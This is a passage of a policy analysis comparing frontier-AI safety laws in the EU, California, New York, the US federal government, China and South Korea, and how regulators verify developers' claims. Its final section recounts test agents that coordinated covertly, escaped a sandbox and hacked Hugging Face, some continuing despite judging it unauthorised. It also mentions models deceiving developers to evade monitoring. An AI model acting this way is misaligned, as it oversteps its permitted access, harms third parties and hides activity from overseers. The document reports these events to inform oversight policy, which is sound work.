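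A developer that does not sign the Code must still meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55, and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of doing so. Once a harmonised European standard exists, following it will give the developer a legal presumption of compliance, which following the Code does not.

The main benefit of signing the Code of Practice is predictability. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. For a year, until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (2026) that a task force for signatories, chaired by the AI Office, first met in January 2026 to coordinate guidance and technical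 work.

About 26 companies initially signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Kroet (2025) of Euronews. By September 2026 the European Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight small organisations listed in April were no longer there, and one had joined. These changes matter little for systemic risk, because the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few developers with the most advanced models. The European Commission reported in 2026 that most of those developers had signed. OpenAI also published an account in July 2026 of how its safety work corresponds to the Code, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

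Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. When it announced the decision in July 2025, xAI said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. In September 2026, Meta was still not on the list of signatories, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

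Kaplan had a point about the Code's scope, since Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, outside testers or six-monthly reports. But a developer cannot sensibly "assess and mitigate" a risk without some idea of how much is acceptable. Meta is legally free to propose a different method, but that will be harder to defend in practice, because the Commission will probably compare it with the detailed Code that most leading developers have accepted.

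### Is the Code too vague, too costly or too lenient?

Critics who find the Code vague can point to its use of the word "appropriate" throughout the chapter. The glossary defines this as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. It defines best practice as the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as best at the time, so the regulated companies help set the standard they must meet.

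The vague wording can be defended on the grounds that a more exact text would soon be out of date. The Code is also much more specific than Article 55 and sets firm numbers where they make sense, as in the incident deadlines. Still, the parts about company organisation have needed explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, covers only the commitment on who within a company is responsible for risk. It offers a detailed checklist for the measure where "the need for clarification is greatest". Such guidance is a reasonable answer to vagueness, although it arrived more than a year after the duties began.

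A company that trains models on this scale can usually bear the cost of meeting the Code's demands. Reaching the systemic-risk threshold takes 10,000 H100s a month, which costs about $14 million at $2 an hour for each chip, counting only the final training run. Employing twenty specialists for two months to meet the Code's demands, at $30,000 a month each, would cost $1.2 million, less than a tenth of that. Protecting the model's weights would add to the cost of compliance, perhaps by a lot.

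The Code also lets smaller companies write less detailed Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. Developers need not repeat assessments that are still valid, and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a free template for a safety framework. However, the cost objection may become stronger, because cheaper computing will bring smaller companies over a fixed threshold.

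Large developers probably worry more about the delay from testing than the expense, because a rival could release a better model during a month of tests. But a rival that sells in the EU has the same duties under Article 55, whether or not it has signed the Code.

The strongest objection is that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. In the example, the developer wrote the definition of a third-tier model and chose the safeguards for it. A less careful company could define its highest tier so that no model would ever reach it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers set their own risk tolerance but replies that they must do so in advance, so they cannot adjust it to suit a model they are about to release.

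That reply is only partly convincing, because a developer can revise its framework between models. It would have to record how and why it did so, justify the new tiers and send the revised framework to the AI Office. The Code therefore lets the regulator see when a developer lowers its standard, but does not prevent it. Whether this is enough depends on whether the AI Office will challenge a weak justification and can check the evidence behind it. Uuk reported that in November 2026 three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to enforce the existing Code fully and build the capacity to verify what developers claim, rather than write a new Code.

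A regulator could instead set the limits itself, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. Those regulators have decades of accident data and agreed methods for measuring risk, while the evaluators in the example cannot estimate to within a factor of ten how many attacks their model would cause. An official limit today would therefore be partly guesswork, which is a good reason to let developers propose the criteria but does not justify accepting their proposals unchallenged.

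### When the duties apply

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models that came onto the EU market on or after that date. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that its own developer trains further as the same model, so a company may be able to keep updating a model from early 2025 without meeting the duties until August 2027.

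In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as tools for sifting CVs, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were delayed, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

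The Omnibus did not change the developers' duties. The consolidated text of Article 53 has no marked changes, and Article 55 is unchanged. Two amendments do affect companies that develop models. They may now process sensitive personal data, such as information on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a model. Strict safeguards apply, and the amendment does not require anyone to look for bias. The AI Office also became solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. OpenAI's ChatGPT is an obvious candidate. National authorities generally still supervise systems like the hospital chatbot, which a separate firm built on a rented model.

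## What risk duties apply in the United States, China and South Korea?

The United States has no federal statute on the risks of frontier models, and the federal government relies on formally voluntary arrangements. California's statute on these risks took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. China requires companies to test public chatbots before launch, mainly for forbidden content. South Korea has safety duties for the largest models but is not yet imposing fines.

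### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts. SB 53 follows their report. In its analysis of SB 53, the State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example trains a successor to its 400-billion-parameter model. Training the old model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, too few for California's law to cover it. Training the new one takes more than 10^26, and the company's revenue is above $500 million, so the company is a "large frontier developer". The new model is even better at finding security flaws.

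The company must publish a "frontier AI framework", much like the safety framework in the EU's Code of Practice. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include the capability thresholds the company uses, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and its protection of unreleased weights. The company must also explain how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The company decides what to write under each heading. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it.

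Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the cuts and keep the full information for five years.

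Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Only the state receives these summaries. This duty is valuable because a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before selling it, and a report at release would come too late.

The risk duties depend heavily on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrow. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. An attack on a power grid in which a gang directs the model step by step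 does not clearly meet any of these three conditions.

Incident reporting is similarly narrow. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Stolen weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the earlier EU example, where criminals used the model to steal a hospital's patient records, the developer had five days to tell the AI Office. In California, it would probably not have to report the theft.

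SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) notes. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

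Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large frontier developers. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York has copied most of California's system. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That version would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A March 2026 amendment removed the ban and aligned the act with California's SB 53. From 1 January 2027,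 large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The remaining differences mostly make New York's version stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and large ones must file a statement with the state identifying their owners. The act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules and enforce it. California has given no agency a comparable power, so New York may be able to make vague duties more specific without another vote in the legislature. But New York's act has no whistleblower section like California's. In December 2025, Hochul announced penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster refers to a cap of $1 million per violation.

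### What happens when a developer breaks its own rules?

Both laws let a state enforce a policy that the developer wrote, and neither limits how much risk a model may pose. If the example company's framework requires a filter and vetted customers for a model this good at hacking, releasing the model without them is a violation. If the company promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", the same release may be lawful. A company that fears penalties therefore has a reason to promise less.

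Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them. A developer that weakens its framework has to explain why in public. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 in its first eleven months, and the best-known accusation shows why one might be hard to win. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law. A court would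 have had to decide what the framework required. SB 53 would be easier to enforce if developers had to state their thresholds and safeguards precisely enough for outsiders to check whether they had followed them.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order therefore covers cyber capabilities but not weapons or loss of control.

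Under the order, federal agencies develop a classified set of tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the main US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Developers can then ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before a limited release to "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

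None of this is compulsory. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. TechTarget questioned from the start whether this would be true in practice, particularly for companies that sell to federal agencies.

### Why critics call the result licensing

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it that month, but the administration has not published it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, that this leaves unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter to the EU's AI Office, which supervises many of the same models.

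Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, August). The argument rests on the sequence of events. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together they do, because every developer has now seen what might follow a refusal.

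Both the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation have made this criticism. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited sources who said that officials had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models, a decision the developers used to make. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for releases.

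That denial may be legally accurate, since no statute requires approval. But OpenAI waited twelve days after the limited release for the reported go-ahead, so the government's view clearly mattered. In some ways, the arrangement is worse for developers than an ordinary licence. An applicant for a licence can usually read the criteria, get a decision with reasons and appeal against it. Here the criteria are secret, and because the government makes only "requests", there is no decision to appeal. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and asks Congress to grant it a temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure and court review.

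### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves".

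The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the commitment on auditors by signing a contract.

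*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the task force also told AI companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior" by their products. The directive followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force warned companies against late notification and inadequate repairs, and that one of its vice chairs will build a reporting system. The same article says the task force gave itself 120 days from 15 October, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

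### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would replace much of this with binding federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would sort developers by revenue and spending on AI, and impose heavier duties on the larger ones.

All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also publish a framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they had followed it. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit.

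An auditor of this kind only compares a company's conduct with its promises, as in California. The bill would also require the very largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion on that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the department its own account, including the verifier's opinion. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

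The verifier would apply an oddly lenient standard. It would accept safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. It would pass easily if it brought $20 billion in benefits, even though few people would knowingly accept those odds. Regulators could write stricter minimum requirements for the assessments, but Congress would do better to limit the risk itself.

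On incident reporting, however, the bill is stronger than California's SB 53. Developers would have to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. When the bill was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor, mentioned an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. The bill would probably cover such an escape, while SB 53 would cover it only if someone was injured or the model had deceived its developer. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with cyber weapons, so it would cover the example of the gang attacking the power grid. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a developer that withheld an incident report for 30 days could owe $30 million.

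### Should federal law displace state law?

A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But a president cannot repeal a state law. Preempting (overriding) one requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

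Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have banned states from regulating model development for three years but spared general state laws, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could still override three state laws on frontier developers. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Its sponsors say in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that developers should face one set of federal rules on catastrophic risk, not a patchwork of state ones. The act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive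 reports and enforce the federal duties.

One argument for a single national rule is that developers sell the same model in every state. Once New York's law takes effect, a developer could have to report the same incident to one agency within 72 hours and to another within 15 days, and more states may add their own deadlines. The federal government also has intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that no state can match. But state laws on frontier models still differ little. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois chose the same thresholds, so a developer can probably use one framework for all three with minor changes.

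One argument for leaving states free to go further is that Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for others "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. States could also correct federal mistakes. For example, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them, so some dangerous models would fall below the federal thresholds as algorithms improve. If states could not regulate those models, nobody would until Congress acted again.

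In November 2026, Trahan outlined a federal floor, a set of minimum duties that states could exceed. Rules would still vary somewhat between states, but a weak federal rule would do less damage. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, which would limit duplication. To keep rules uniform within the state, SB 53 also overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

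A federal minimum that states can exceed seems the better choice while federal law is untested. A national limit on how strict state rules can be would be easier to defend if the FRONTIER Act's verifiers had worked well for several years and regulators could lower the Act's thresholds as well as raise them.

The next Congress will probably have to decide the question. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and it does not appear to have moved since, including after the November midterms. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

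### China's tests before launch

China's Interim Measures of 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file its service with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company tests the service itself or hires someone else to, then sends the results, test questions and lists of blocked keywords to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there run their own tests and pass the file to the national office. A firm that builds an app on a model already on file usually goes through a shorter local registration. The regulator said 302 services had completed the full filing by the end of 2024.

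TC260-003, a Chinese technical document from 2024, set exact pass marks for the assessment, and a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, including calls to overthrow the state, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and unreliable medical answers. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

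These numbers are much firmer than anything in the EU's Code or in SB 53, and an official can check them. They suit political content and everyday chatbot errors better than catastrophic risks, because a model could pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000 even if one of them contained a workable recipe for a nerve agent. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 does address loss of control and weapons, but it is guidance and creates no duty to test for them.

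Regulators can warn a company that breaks the Interim Measures, order it to correct the problem or suspend its service, and fine it under other laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. The filing requirement is the main sanction, because a company cannot lawfully launch without a filing. Neither the EU nor California gives its regulator that kind of control over a release.

### South Korea's duties and grace period

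Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of "high-performance" AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its life, and to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT but do not have to publish them. These duties broadly resemble those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but South Korea has no counterpart to the Code's 40-page Safety and Security chapter.

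The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry can fine an operator over a poor risk assessment only if the operator disobeys an order to correct the problem or stop. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year from 22 January 2026, during which it will generally not impose fines, so none is likely before late January 2027. Even then, the sum would be trivial to any company able to train a model with 10^26 operations, so compliance will depend on the ministry's orders and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with it.

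### The duties compared

| Law or arrangement | Who must assess risk | What developers must publish | Who sees the rest | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Framework; report on each new model | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
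| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Framework; report on each new model | Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster |
| Executive Order 14409 and White House Accord | Nobody by law; six companies have agreed to hire auditors | Timetable for safety controls, under the accord | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No legal penalty |
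| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large developers; licensed verifiers also assess the very largest | Framework; report on each new model; redacted audits and assessments | Commerce Department; US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in see some of it | Up to $1 million per violation per day for most duties |
| China Interim Measures | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Name and filing number of the model | National and provincial internet regulators | Warning, correction order or suspension; fines under other laws |
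| South Korea AI Basic Act | Operators of high-performance AI | No safety report | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won for disobeying an order; generally no fines during the grace period |

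## Can regulators check what developers tell them?

A regulator can easily see whether a developer has written a safety framework or a Model Report, but finding out whether the contents are true is much harder. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand evidence and test models itself since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent several rounds of questions, and the Commission had announced no evaluation or fine. California's SB 53 gives the agency that receives incident reports no power to test models.

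### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office require any developer of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation, test results and other evidence of compliance. In the earlier hacking example, the developer told the AI Office that testers had failed to get past its filter. The AI Office could ask for the records of those tests, including how many people tried, for how long and with what tools. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office's other powers depend on this one, because it cannot judge compliance without reliable information.

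If the documents leave doubts, or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can do this itself or appoint independent experts, and it can request access through an API or by other means, including access to the source code. Testers who use the same API as customers will encounter the same filter, so they can check whether the filter works but not what the model could do without it.

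Under Article 101, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million also applies to obstruction, such as ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or denying access to a model. The article does not contain the lower cap for obstruction that Christoph gives, 1% or €7.5 million. This is fortunate, because under a 1% cap a company would risk only a third as much by hiding evidence of a breach as by admitting it. The Commission can fine a company for refusing a request even if it finds no other breach, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

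### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, calls that title misleading in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Mätzler, the AI Office expected companies to have already worked out whether the rules covered their models, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

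The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful because an employee who saw a test cut short can identify it to officials, who may not otherwise know which records to ask for.

The most prominent questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked other organisations during tests. The Commission had asked both companies for information by 9 October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Virkkunen said the following week that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The AI Office sent the requests after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in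 Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Uuk reports that the Commission asked for more information in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

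The Commission is preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Four months without a fine under the AI Act is not slow by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares the act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission began enforcing that law's duties on the largest platforms in August 2023 and opened a case against X within months, but it didn't impose its first fine under it, €120 million on X, until December 2025.

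Staffing is a more serious problem. The unit that uses the new powers had 36 people in July 2026, according to the technology news site The Next Web. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that the Digital Services Act team was larger and had years of experience with competition cases, and that few independent experts are qualified to test frontier models.

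Working full time, 36 people could test roughly 20 new models a year. This assumes that five people spend the Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days on each of its four compulsory risks, which comes to about 400 person-days per model. The AI Office therefore cannot routinely repeat developers' tests. It has to choose a few claims to check, and it depends on developers, employees or victims to tell it where to look.

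### What happened at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of a model escaping its developer's control began as a safety test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The models worked as agents, able to run commands and pursue a task over many steps. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with attacks. It kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The agents could install software only through an internal service.

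The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and a research model of similar size that did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for cooperation between agents, and never meant to release it.

OpenAI had warnings weeks earlier. According to its technical report, agents in training runs began using the software service in May to leave each other notes, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both the notes and the internet access at about that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were probing OpenAI's research network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of it, closed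 the known gaps and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the communication between agents was.

The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They got in with login details accidentally left public and software flaws that nobody had known about. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first getting in, they had administrator-level control across several groups of servers. About 1,200 agents found the shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

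OpenAI attributes much of this to tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents carried on after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, while others refused to take part. The attack did not benefit the agents. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had obtained it.

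Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without outside help and disclosed it on 16 July, not knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm went off at OpenAI after agents had attacked its internal systems again. On 20 July, OpenAI staff connected that attack to the Hugging Face intrusion, nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face.

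OpenAI's first account, published on 21 July, did not mention the warnings of May and June, which appeared in the full report on 26 August. OpenAI was still investigating in July, so the omission may not have been deliberate, but it shows how much an early voluntary disclosure can leave out.

No regulator discovered the incident. An official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their own incident before going public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). In the United States, OpenAI said it had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

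Anthropic then reviewed its own hacking tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, according to an article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). In those cases, an outside contractor had left internet access open by mistake. Without this review, the incidents might never have become known.

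### Would any existing duty have caught it?

A senior official at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this is because most of the law's reporting duties depend on actual harm. The only exception is the duty covering models that deceive their developer.

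Arnold and Llerena think the incident may have met that duty's conditions on deception and type of test. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, although whether that was deception is debatable, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. The condition on catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way, so their laws have the same gap. Arnold and Llerena object that an agency would often need a report before it could tell whether these conditions were met. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

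EU law handles incident reporting better. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable under the AI Act but warns that future ones may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, but the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI had signed the Code and on 20 July linked its models to the attack, so it had until 25 July to report it.

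However, if a developer stops an escape at the edge of its own network, the incident may not cause the kind of harm the Act requires. OpenAI has reported at least one incident that caused no damage. In September, it filed a report on a hijacked German wiki, the first serious-incident report since enforcement began, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

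It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke any EU rule before it had something to report. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The exemption is a strong defence for the research model, which OpenAI never planned to sell, but a weaker one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to selected partners in June, if that release included the EU. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that arise from development as well as from release and use. Commission sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better, since the most capable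 models are often still unreleased, but a court may find the exemption too clear to set aside.

Several American bills would widen the duty to report. A bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. Another, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It would therefore not cover this incident, even though its sponsors cite the incident as a reason for the bill.

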